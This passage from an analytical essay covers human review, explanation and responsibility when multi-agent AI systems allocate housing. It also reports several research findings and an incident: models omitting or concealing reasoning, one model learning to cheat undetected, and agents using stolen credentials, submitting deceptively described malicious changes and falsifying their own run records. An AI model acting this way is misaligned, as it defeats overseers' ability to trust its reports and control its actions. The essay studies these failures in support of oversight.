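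The requirement about timing can fall short when agents act before a person reviews their work. Suppose the fourth agent provisionally books rooms as soon as the ratings arrive, and the hostels' agents release the remaining rooms to other customers. The official still sees the list before it takes effect, but the rooms she would need to change it are no longer available. For her involvement to matter, the office would have to place a checkpoint before the bookings as well as before the signature.

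Section 80 also contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services, under which a decision is "entirely" automated only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. The housing official's signature would easily pass that test, because an opportunity is enough even if she never uses it. For ordinary organisations, ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, stating whether human involvement in certain cases is meaningful. They could tighten the test or make a signature sufficient.

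The guidance is also unsettled. The ICO's consultation closed on May 29, but its November 13 report, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code is to follow. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the code is unlikely to take effect before 2027, but courts will then have to take it into account in relevant cases.

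The ICO opened a call for evidence on AI agents on October 8. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the regulator suggests registering each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and set permissions. The regulator also points out that the sources and recipients of data can change each time an agent runs. A register would help the city find out whose assessor had acted, but even with four registered owners, there could still be nobody in charge of the list.

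### California and decisions about workers

California's legislature chose a narrower subject, firing and disciplining workers. Its bill SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act of 2026, had gone to the governor by early September. As passed, it bars employers from relying solely on automated decision systems for these decisions. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains that an employer relying "primarily" on such a system has further duties, including human review and notices to the worker. According to *The California tech bills passed in session’s final hours* (2026), the reviewer has to corroborate the decision, and the worker can ask to see the data behind it.

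The middle category is useful because most disputes will concern managers who did something, but not much. Like the SCHUFA judgment, it focuses on how heavily a person relies on the system. A duty to corroborate also requires more than a duty to look, because the reviewer needs some basis for the decision other than the system's recommendation.

When several agents are involved, a manager may seem to have independent grounds for a decision when she does not. In a warehouse, for example, one agent might count a worker's errors, another grade his performance and a third recommend dismissal. If the manager asks a fourth agent to check the recommendation and it replies with a summary of the first agent's error counts, she has two documents that agree but rest on the same counts. To check the recommendation independently, she would have to look at some of the errors herself or ask the worker about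 them.

Separate rules from California's privacy regulator cover a wider range of decisions by businesses, including those on housing. Their duties on automated decisions apply from January 1, 2027. The rules count a human as involved only if that person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. A city office isn't a business, so the rules wouldn't cover the official, but they could apply to a large private landlord that used the same four agents.

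### The tests side by side

| Test | Who must be involved | At what point | With what power | With what proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22, with the regulators' guidelines | Someone competent to assess the decision | Before the decision; under an exception, afterwards on request | To change the decision | The controller must be able to demonstrate compliance |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Trained overseers chosen by the deployer | While the system is in use | To disregard, override or reverse an output, or stop the system | The provider's technical documentation and the system's logs |
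| UK Act of 2025, with the ICO's draft guidance | A trained person who understands the system | In every case, before the decision applies | To alter the decision at her discretion | A record of how she was involved |
| California SB 947, as passed | A human reviewer | When an employer relies primarily on a system to fire or discipline | To review and corroborate the decision | Notice to the worker, who can request the data |

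The official's signature would satisfy none of these tests in substance, although the AI Act's design duty would fall mainly on the system's provider. All four tests also depend on a person being able to identify the output she is supposed to judge. In a group of agents, the output that mattered may be a message one agent sent another hours before anything reached her.

### Staged compliance

Critics can object that organisations will meet such rules with sham reviews. An organisation can train the official for an afternoon, give her a button marked "override" and log each click as a review. An agent could even draft her reasons, so that every file contained a different and plausible note in her name. Green's objection that human review can legitimise a bad system is stronger here, because the law itself would make the system appear legitimate. The ICO offers some evidence of the problem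 in its draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which reports that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, though inconsistency can come from confusion as well as pretence.

The law affects how much an organisation gains by pretending that a person is involved in its decisions. Under the GDPR, a city without a suitable exception must find a reviewer or give up automated allocation. Under the British rules, it can choose between real human involvement and automation with safeguards. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* presents the same choice to employers who use recruitment tools. The British approach makes it easier to be honest about human involvement, but it also allows more decisions that nobody reviews.

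Defenders of the rules reply that courts and regulators can examine actual practice as well as the paperwork. The CJEU did so when it relied on how banks treated low scores. The ICO took a similar approach to reviewers in 2019. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarises the ICO's view that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output. Frequent agreement alone proves little about whether they have done so. The ICO also wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the system.

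A recent case shows both the strength and the limits of this reply. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly for suspending drivers' accounts automatically. Software had blocked drivers temporarily on suspicion of fraud or for low customer ratings, and permanently if the low ratings persisted. The French regulator, which worked on the case, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the Dutch authority found no human intervention at all in these decisions. Uber disagrees, and a spokesperson said in Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that the company's policies include human reviews. A regulator was thus willing to impose one of the largest fines in GDPR history on a company that cites such policies.

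But the authority found no human involvement at all, so the case gives little indication of how it would treat a reviewer with 72 seconds per file. The proceedings were also slow. Drivers complained through a human rights group in 2020, and the decision, which covered incidents from 2018 to 2022, came in 2026. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber has stopped the violations and appealed, and there is no final judgment. More than 170 drivers had noticed that their accounts were blocked and joined forces, but a mother who doesn't get a room has no reason to suspect that the official signed without a real review, and she doesn't know the other applicants.

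The reply is therefore sound in principle, but someone must collect the evidence for it in advance. An inspector at the housing office could compare the time stamps on the official's approvals with the length of the files, count how often she changed a rating, and ask for the results of tests with planted errors. None of the four laws expressly requires such tests. The inspector would also need the messages between the agents, because even a reviewer who catches every error in the final list could miss a family that the fourth agent dropped in the second round.

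## Explaining what a group of agents did

Even with a record of every message between the agents, an inspector may be unable to tell the mother of two why she didn't get a room. Explaining an outcome means giving the reasons it came about, while justifying it means giving reasons it was right. A typing error, for example, can fully explain a refusal without justifying it. An applicant usually wants both an explanation and a justification, and the city may struggle to give her either when several agents produced the result.

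### Four things to explain

One family's ratings fell from five, five and two to four, four and three after the second reading, and it got no room. Someone who asks why could be asking about any of four things:

- a model's output, such as the first rating of two;
- an agent's action, such as sending the file back;
- an exchange between agents, such as the one in which the ratings moved closer together;
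- the joint outcome, which is that the family has no room.

These require different evidence. An engineer can study the rating of two by deleting a sentence from the letter and checking whether the model now returns a five. To explain why the fourth agent sent the file back, she also needs its instructions and the software around the model. To explain the exchange, she needs to know what each assessor received from the others.

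She could get all of this right and still not know why the family has no room, because her work explains only the family's rating of four. Whether a four was enough depended on the number of rooms, the ratings of the other 399 applicants and the rule for ranking them. The same rating would have got the family a room on a day with fewer applicants.

Woodgate, Collins and colleagues point out in *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems* that we cannot always infer a system's behaviour from its individual agents. Individual agents do not explain all failures either. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites a study of more than 1,600 records of multi-agent runs, which found that coordination breakdowns and system design flaws do as much harm as the errors of individual models.

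Anyone who knows all the ratings, all the exchanges, the ranking rule and the number of rooms can work out who gets a room. This is a good reason to record the rule and the other files along with the messages. But even someone who knows everything about how a group reached its result may find that the group had no coherent reason for it.

### Two majorities and a refusal

Suppose the city also pays emergency aid to applicants who have both a low income and an urgent need. The three assessors judge both conditions and then recommend whether to pay.

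| | Is the income low? | Is the need urgent? | Should the city pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assessor B | Yes | No | No |
| Assessor C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each assessor applies the city's rule correctly to its own findings. A majority finds the income low and a majority finds the need urgent, but a majority recommends refusal. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in panels of judges. The philosopher Philip Pettit later generalised it and called it the "discursive dilemma".

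The official now has to write to the applicant. The city's rule allows refusal only if the income is too high or the need isn't urgent. She can't give either reason, because most of the assessors found the income low and most found the need urgent. She could truthfully write that two of three assessors recommended refusal and that the office follows the majority. This explains the refusal but doesn't justify it, because the rule makes aid depend on income and need. Explaining each assessor's recommendation separately doesn't help either, because B and C have coherent but different reasons, and most of the group rejects each reason.

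The office could instead take the majority on each condition and apply the rule to the results. It would then pay, and the official could give the reasons, although only one of the three assessors recommended payment. The choice of method also affects how many people get aid. Suppose each assessor judges each condition correctly 80 percent of the time, independently. Of 100 applicants who meet both conditions, about 80 would get aid if the office voted on the conditions, but only about 70 if it voted on the recommendation. Of 100 who meet only one condition, about nine would wrongly get aid if the office voted on the conditions, and about seven if it voted on the recommendation. These figures are invented, but they show that designers can't treat the method as a technical detail.

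Another voting rule would not remove the difficulty. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), Christian List and Pettit proved that no method can meet three modest requirements and always produce complete and consistent group judgements on connected questions like these. The method must accept any consistent set of individual judgements, count all members equally, and settle each question only by the members' answers to that question, in the same way for every question. Voting on the conditions avoids the inconsistency by dropping the last requirement, since the members' own recommendations no longer count. Letting assessor A decide alone would drop the requirement to count all members equally.

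The proof holds for people as well as for agents. So when the official reads the messages, they can't assume that every result has a coherent reason behind it. This doesn't mean that every group contradicts itself, since the assessors agree on most files.

### Why the applicant is owed an explanation

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people have a moral right to explanations from institutions that make important decisions about them. Her argument starts from an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's interests and values to decision-makers and further them within the institution. People need to know the rules before a decision so that they can plan, and they need to know afterwards how the institution applied those rules so that they can contest mistakes.

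The next premise is that when an institution has power over people and they can't easily avoid it, they need explanations to protect this interest. The mother of two can't take her application to a competing city. She needs to know what the rule is, how it led to her result, and what is supposed to justify the rule.

Vredenburgh then relies on the common view that an interest grounds a right if it is important enough and protecting it doesn't burden others too much. Her remaining premise is that explaining is usually an acceptable burden. If all this is correct, institutions owe people explanations even where no law requires them.

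An independent audit can't fully replace explanations, though it might protect applicants better than an explanation they can't assess. The auditor could check the agents for errors but doesn't know that the sister lives in a single room. Only the applicant can point this out, and she will do so only if she learns that the letter counted against her. The premise about cost is easier to challenge, because an explanation may help some applicants game the rules or require the city to buy simpler and less accurate agents. Vredenburgh's argument allows for these drawbacks, so it supports a strong claim to an explanation but not an unlimited one.

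The discursive dilemma shows why the argument requires more than a vote count as an explanation. An applicant who is correctly told that "two of three assessors recommended refusal" still doesn't know whether to send payslips or an eviction notice.

### The ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria

Under Article 15 of the EU's GDPR, people subject to some automated decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the CJEU ruled on this right in case C-203/22, in which a mobile phone company had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria to refuse a customer a contract costing ten euros a month.

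The court held that this entitles her to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that a company could tell the person how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. If the company claims that answering would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs both sides' interests.

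This suits the housing office fairly well. A file of all the messages between the agents would fail the test, because the court considered that kind of step-by-step account insufficient. The applicant may ask about the procedure the city actually applied, so the explanation should arguably cover how the fourth agent combines the assessors' answers. As in SCHUFA, though, the court was considering only one company's score.

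Its suggestion about different data works well for the refused aid. Two of the three assessors would have recommended payment if the applicant had convinced assessor B that her need was urgent or assessor C that her income was low. The official can therefore tell her that stronger evidence on either point would have changed the result. But she might reasonably ask why she has to prove what most of the assessors already accept, and the official has no good answer to that.

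To give such advice, the city must know what would have happened if one thing had been different. Anyone can work this out on paper when there are three answers and a simple vote, but longer exchanges require other methods.

### Which agent, and at which step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can find the source of a failure in the record of a multi-agent run. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 systems. For each failure, three experts named the agent responsible and the step where it made the decisive error.

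In their definition, a mistake is decisive if correcting it would turn failure into success. An analyst takes a failed run, replaces agent i's action at step t with a correct one, keeps the earlier steps unchanged and adjusts the later ones accordingly. If the run then succeeds, the pair (i, t) is a decisive error. If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the cause of the failure.

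The experts needed about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their first answers. The models did much worse. They were best at finding the agent responsible for a failure when given the whole record at once, and were right in 53.5 percent of cases. Showing them the record one step at a time worked best for finding the step responsible, but their accuracy was 14.2 percent. On the longest records, which had 93 to 130 steps, accuracy in finding the step fell to nearly zero.

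Even so, the models usually identified the agent that caused the most failures across a whole set of records. That could help the city decide which supplier to complain to, but it is little use to an individual applicant who wants to know what went wrong with her file.

The models in that experiment are now old, and several groups have built on the work. *AgenTracer* reports that a small model trained to trace failures outperformed much larger general models on Who&When by up to 18.18 percent. Chen and colleagues, in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), found that accuracy improved by up to 76.5 percent when the analysing model had complete records instead of partial ones, because partial records leave out inputs that reveal many of the causes. This is a reason for the city to require suppliers, by contract, to record what each agent received as well as what it sent.

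In *Who&When Pro*, Liu and colleagues addressed the doubts about the experts' labels. They replayed the beginning of a successful run exactly, inserted an error and let the run continue. They kept a run only if the error turned success into failure, according to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the resulting dataset. This gave them 12,326 failed runs with a known cause.

But inserted errors can leave traces that natural ones don't. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that the records of one agent in the dataset contain no written reasoning after the faulty step. A rule that picks the last step with reasoning therefore finds the error 99.7 percent of the time, without examining what went wrong.

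By October 2026, models had become far better at tracing the failures of single agents. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left single-agent runs out of its test because performance on them was "nearly saturated", though some of that success may come from telltale signs such as the missing reasoning. Multi-agent runs remain harder. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared methods on Who&When, and all of them were still markedly worse at identifying the step that caused a failure than the agent responsible.

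Better models may not solve the whole problem, because the task assumes that each failure has one right answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure often has several plausible causes and that earlier tests underestimated models by accepting only one. The refused aid is an example. If the applicant in fact met both conditions, then B was wrong about her need and C about her income. Correcting either mistake would have led to payment, so both were decisive. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the earlier mistake gets the blame, but the assessors work in parallel, so the order of their answers in the record is arbitrary. And if the designers had let the assessors vote on each condition, the applicant would have been paid despite both mistakes. The voting rule is therefore also a cause of the refusal, but an analysis that can name only an agent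 and a step cannot include it.

### How far to trust written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text looks like a ready-made explanation. The official might hope to learn from assessor C's chain of thought why it judged the income too high.

Experiments in 2025 showed that a model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that written reasoning is more informative when a task is too hard for the model to complete without it. A model can use a hint in a multiple-choice question without writing out its reasoning,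 but it needs to do so for a long break-in.

Training can also make a model's written reasoning a less reliable record of what it did. In another 2025 study, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a second model to read the reasoning of a model that cheated on programming tasks. This caught much more cheating than checking only its actions. When they then penalised the model in training for reasoning about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it.

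These studies concern models that companies have since replaced, so their percentages are out of date. The records of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face provide newer evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20 percent of the agents clearly wanted to tamper with the records of their actions to deceive the scorer they imagined. Yet the agents discussed these plans openly in their reasoning and didn't seem interested in disguising it. The investigators aren't sure why, but they suspect the agents had learned not to worry about a scorer reading their reasoning, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on it.

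As of late 2026, an agent's written reasoning is useful evidence of what it was trying to do, especially over a long and difficult task. But an agent can act on something it never mentions, so an omission from the reasoning proves little. The value of the reasoning also depends on developers not rewarding or punishing what it contains. If a city graded its assessors on how fair their reasoning sounded, the reasoning could come to sound fairer while the ratings stayed the same.

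Even if each agent gave a completely honest account of its reasoning, that account would explain only what that agent did. Assessors B and C could each set out exactly why they recommended refusal, and the official would be able to explain both recommendations but still not say on which ground the city refused.

### An AI model reads the records

Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the July attack, had to explain an exchange among about 1,200 agents. They had six days on OpenAI's premises and received some 1,300 records of individual runs, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). If the average record had only a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, one person reading 240 words a minute would need about 34 working years to read them all.

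They therefore used agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search the records and select passages for people to read. The computing would have cost about $400,000 if OpenAI had not provided it for free. They write that an investigation like this would have been completely infeasible in the time they had without the agents.

They also raise three doubts about these helpers. The first is that the helpers make mistakes. One agent overlooked a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another reported differences between two datasets that didn't exist. The helpers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, so people could check only some of it.

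The investigators also worried about bias, because GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a harmless-sounding description. The helper that summarised the episode didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second helper, asked to review the case, said the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents on the message board had approved the change.

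Finally, the helpers might have deceived Wijk and colleagues. About 5 percent of the agents involved in the attack were themselves instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers noticed no lies in the analysis but aren't confident that they would have detected any.

The records were incomplete, and some were falsified. The investigators estimate that they had records of a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board. Some of the rest was lost when the agents' working environments were reset. Agents had deliberately put false entries in at least 96 records, about 7 percent. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that prints the word "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". All the falsifications the investigators found were small and obvious, but skilful ones would be harder to find.

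The main findings are still credible, because people read many of the key passages, and the message board and the agents' own records, which are separate sources, largely match on who wrote what. The finer claims, especially those about how common each motive was, are less certain. Explanations of large exchanges now tend to depend on another AI model, whose work also needs checking. This gives caseworkers at the housing office another reason to read a sample of files without an agent's help.

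### What builders want to see

People who build multi-agent systems don't agree on what should be visible. Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 employees of one large technology company who had each built such a system and used it in their work. Some wanted to see inside the system to find faults. One wanted to see what information each agent had at each point, because a decision could go wrong there. Several preferred to give users a summary of what the system is for and what it can't do. Those concerned with compliance wanted records that let an auditor trace how the system reached an answer and which data it used.

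These aims can conflict. Naik and colleagues point out that the detail developers need can overwhelm users, and that a summary simple enough for users can leave out what an auditor needs. The city would therefore need at least three accounts of the same refusal: a full record for the engineers, a checkable history for the inspector and a short letter for the mother of two. Someone would also have to make sure the letter matches the record.

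The "catch-22" of the title is about timing. One interviewee thought that organisations need transparency once they rely on a system, but that early customers mainly want proof that it works. Another said that developers usually start to think about transparency when something goes wrong. By then it may be too late, because nobody can reconstruct an input that the system never stored. Thirteen people from one company can't represent the industry, and the interviews recorded their opinions rather than how transparent their systems were. But these people decide what a system records, and if they are typical, the first applicants to ask for an explanation may find that nobody kept the evidence needed to give one.

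### Watching the coordination itself

Bohr argued in 2026 that people who try to explain individual outputs after the fact are examining the wrong thing. He considers it a category error to apply tools designed for human decision-makers to a process spread across many machines, as current rules do. He proposes "coordination transparency", which means observing and steering the interaction between agents while it happens. Its four components are interaction logging, live coordination monitoring, intervention hooks and boundary conditions.

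At the housing office, interaction logging would store every message between the four agents. A live monitor could show how often the assessors change their ratings after reading one another's reasons. An intervention hook would let a caseworker stop the second round for one file or for all of them. A boundary condition could bar an assessor from changing its rating unless it cites something in the file that it had missed before.

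This examines the right thing, because the second round lowered the family's rating and no study of a single assessor would have revealed that. But it is less clear that the city would understand the result better, rather than just have more data about it. At 30 messages per case, the log would grow by 12,000 messages a day. OpenAI's staff had an alert and could see agents communicating in June, but they still advised against stopping the run.

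Woodgate and colleagues distinguish transparency from interpretability. A system is transparent to an observer to the degree that she can observe the relevant information about it, and interpretable to the degree that this information reduces her uncertainty or improves her predictions. To test whether the monitor makes the system more interpretable, the city could have caseworkers use it for a month, then ask them to predict what would happen to a file if the letter were in another language or if the second round were left out. If their predictions were no better than before, the monitor would have made the system more transparent without making it easier to understand.

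Such predictions need to be checked, and the city could do this by adapting the two-language test that its project manager never ran. It would translate one family's letter and leave the day's other files unchanged. Because language models can give different answers to the same input, it would have to repeat the test many times. If the family got a room in 15 of 100 runs with the original letter and in 80 of 100 with the translation, the official would have good evidence that the language of the letter mattered. This would explain the joint outcome in a way close to what the court suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case. The understanding would come from the experiments, but Bohr's logs would make them possible, since the city can't repeat a process it hasn't recorded.

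His boundary conditions also depend on prior understanding. Only someone who already suspected that the assessors were drifting towards one another would think of the rule about citing new evidence. Woodgate and colleagues warn that giving agents more information may also make the overall result worse, because the agents may pursue their own aims more efficiently. The hostels' booking agents might do this if they could read the city's log.

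Explanations after the fact still matter, and the charge of a category error goes too far if it means otherwise. Live monitoring may prevent some wrong refusals, but applicants whom the city refuses will still ask why, and steering during the process will not give them a reason.

### Human organisations are opaque too

Defenders of AI-only collaboration can object that this holds agents to a standard that people don't meet. Large offices lose files, and committees reach compromises that no member can defend. People also can't reliably explain their own choices. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly preferred the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason.

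The objection is right that the same standard should apply to agents and human institutions. Kornhauser and Sager found their paradox among judges, and Vredenburgh's argument applies to any powerful institution, however it makes decisions. If a human committee refused the aid by the same votes, its secretary would find the letter just as hard to write. A city that never explained its refusals before it bought the agents can't blame them for the lack of explanations now.

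In one respect, agents are easier to explain than people, because the city can rerun an agent's past decision with one input changed and see whether the outcome differs, which it can't do with a committee. To rerun a decision, the city must have stored the inputs, and the suppliers must keep the old versions of their models available, even if they release new ones every few weeks.

Human groups have a different advantage, which comes more from their habits than from their minds. Three caseworkers who discuss a case together will probably notice that they have accepted both conditions for payment but are about to refuse it. If they have to sign a joint statement of reasons, they won't be able to write it and will go back to the evidence. The four agents have no step at which they would notice the conflict unless someone designs one. A short program could compare the majorities on the two conditions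 with the majority on payment and send every conflict to a caseworker before the refusal takes effect. The caseworker might telephone the applicant and conclude that her income is low but her need can wait a week. The official could then give that reason in the letter, and the applicant could dispute it by giving the date of her eviction.

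## Responsibility gaps

The family whose foreign-language letter one assessor misread could get a full explanation of its refusal and still find no one to blame. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when someone ought to be responsible for a harm but no one meets the conditions for responsibility. A wrong decision by a city office can leave such a gap because people normally expect someone to answer for it, whereas nobody expects to find a culprit for an avalanche.

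### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, applied the idea to machines that learn. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she knows the relevant facts and has enough control over it.
- Neither the makers nor the users of some learning machines can predict or control them well enough.
- Therefore, no person is responsible for some of the harm these machines cause.

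He supports the first premise with ordinary practice, in which the operating manual divides responsibility between user and manufacturer. A man who burns down his house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Sometimes neither party has control. If a technician on Earth loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, society blames nobody and shares the cost.

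Matthias illustrates the second premise with a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but it can't rule out this wait, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias thought society could not realistically give up such machines, so it would have to deal with the responsibility gap.

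The housing office doesn't fit this description exactly, because a language model's settings usually stay fixed while it is in use. But Matthias also argued that as a programmer loses influence over a machine, the machine's operating environment gains influence. Each assessor's environment includes the reasons it receives from the other two, so a supplier can test its own agent thoroughly and still not know how it will behave in the second round.

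The argument is weaker on what a person would be responsible for. In a footnote, Matthias allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. A person who throws bricks off a roof with her eyes shut can't predict whom she will hit, but nobody excuses her for that. Likewise, someone who uses an unpredictable system may be able to foresee the kind of harm it will do, even if they can't foresee who will be harmed. So the argument establishes a responsibility gap only where it was reasonable to use the system.

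### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that Matthias described only one of at least four connected problems:

- In a culpability gap, nobody can fairly be blamed for a wrong, because everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. This is Matthias's problem.
- In a moral accountability gap, people can no longer explain their reasons and actions to one another. A doctor may be unable to tell a patient why a program led her to a diagnosis, and the housing official can't tell a colleague why a family received a four.
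- In a public accountability gap, citizens can't get an explanation for the decisions of public bodies. Discretion has moved from caseworkers to software engineers and data analysts, often at private companies whose work the public can't easily examine.
- In an active responsibility gap, the people who design or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. The project manager who chose the second reading thought she was choosing a technical setting.

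Active responsibility concerns the future, while the other three forms concern the past. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci illustrate a missing sense of duty with a manager who sincerely believes that her product's effects on users' privacy and well-being are not her concern. Soldiers with a new weapon system may know their duties but lack the training to resist pressure from their superiors.

The gaps need different remedies. An honest letter from the city would help close the public accountability gap even if nobody deserved blame. Closing the active responsibility gap can also prevent a culpability gap later. If the project manager knows she has a duty to test the four agents together, she will either find the fault or be culpable for not looking.

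Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that responsibility gaps can arise without machines that learn. Bureaucracies and companies produced culpability gaps long before AI, which adds technical opacity to the problem.

### The problem of many hands

Thompson (1980) called that older difficulty the problem of many hands. Many officials contribute in many ways to a government's decisions, so it is hard to say who is morally responsible for them. It is common to hold either the person at the top or the whole organisation responsible, but Thompson thought that both answers distort the idea of responsibility. He proposed examining each official by causal and volitional criteria (roughly, what she brought about and whether she did so knowingly and freely) and then weighing her excuses. "My signature changed nothing" is a causal excuse, and "I had no way of knowing" is a volitional one.

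Responsible people may exist even if they are hard to find. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the current concept of a gap is defective and should be split into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". At the housing office, the family's complaint that it can't find out whose choice lost it the room should be kept separate from the official's complaint that her formal power gives her little control. Better records would help the family but would not give the official more control.

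AI-only collaboration makes Thompson's method harder to apply. In an office staffed by people, an investigator can question everyone who handled a file that day. At the housing office, AI agents did most of that day's work, so she has to question people who wrote a specification or signed a contract months earlier and had never heard of the family.

### A test for a responsibility void

In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees call an outcome a "responsibility void" if it results from the interaction of individuals but no one is responsible for it. A void exists if nobody meets all three of their conditions for responsibility. The person must be an agent who can form intentions and tell right from wrong, her action must have contributed causally to the outcome, and she must have had a reasonable opportunity to avoid contributing.

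Under a test from legal theory, an action causally contributes to an outcome if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for that outcome. When all three assessors rate a family at two and the majority decides, changing any one rating would not change the result. But any two of the ratings are enough for the result, and each is necessary to its pair, so all three assessors contributed. Nobody can escape responsibility just by saying that the others would have produced the same result.

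The avoidance condition is stricter. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees introduce an "avoidance potential" to define precisely when one could reasonably have demanded that a person act differently.

To apply the test to the refused family, suppose every agent met its specification. Each supplier's contract allows its assessor to misread 2 percent of letters in other languages, and each assessor misreads exactly that share, independently of the others. At least one of the three then misreads about 5.9 percent of these letters (1 − 0.98³). Each time, either the mistake itself or the resulting disagreement lowers the rating of a family that should have had a five. If the office had taken the majority of the first answers, the error would have required at least two assessors to misread the same letter, which happens with about 0.12 percent of letters. The second reading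 made the error roughly fifty times as common, although no agent broke its specification.

The engineers who built the third assessor are agents in the required sense, and its misreading contributed to the refusal. They couldn't have prevented every misreading, but they could have told the city that letters in other languages caused most of the assessor's errors. If they did, they have a good excuse; otherwise, they bear some responsibility.

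The other two suppliers have a better excuse. Their agents read the letter correctly and contributed to the refusal only by lowering their ratings in the second round. The city's procedure required them to reconsider, and an agent that refused would have breached its specification. Unless these suppliers knew that their agents yielded too easily, they had no reasonable opportunity to prevent the refusal.

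The city's project manager chose the second reading, which contributed to the refusal. If the contracts permitted the two-language test that she never ran, she meets all three conditions and there is no responsibility gap. If a contract forbade the test, the same question applies to whoever accepted that contract for a system that ranks people in need. The city would also have an excuse only if it had tested the system as carefully as anyone could reasonably ask and still missed the fault.

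The official also contributed, because the list took effect only once she signed it. But she had 72 seconds for the case and little more than the final rating to go by, so she had no reasonable opportunity to avoid this error. She may still have had a reasonable opportunity to tell her superiors that she couldn't do the job properly.

A responsibility void is therefore possible here, but it is less likely than it appears and probably wouldn't last. What counts as a reasonable opportunity depends on what people have reason to suspect. Once a family has complained about a misread letter, the city can no longer claim it had no reason to suspect such errors.

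The test may still give an unsatisfying answer, because different people can be responsible for different features of the outcome. Braham and van Hees call this fragmentation. One supplier may be responsible for hiding a weakness and the project manager for a procedure that spread its effects, while nobody is responsible for the refusal as a whole. They prove that, for a large class of situations, a procedure in which no single participant dictates the result can rule out voids only by allowing fragmentation. The city therefore can't eliminate both problems just by choosing a better voting rule.

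Kropp and Renner (2026) point out in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility* that fragmentation is worse when the participants know little about one another. They discuss a boy with obsessive-compulsive disorder whose therapy might include a wristband that detects stress, so that his therapists would depend on sensor data whose processing they barely understand. They conclude that responsibility arises within the whole network of people and machines, so no individual actor can hold it. That goes too far for the housing office, because the project manager did something specific that she could have done differently, and a description of the whole network could make this easy to overlook.

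### Moral crumple zones

A responsibility gap also puts people close to the harm at risk of unfair blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite John Danaher's point that people who want to see someone punished may look for a scapegoat. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a related pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

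One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which many people blamed on the operators. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The design of the control room had made the operators' mistakes likely.

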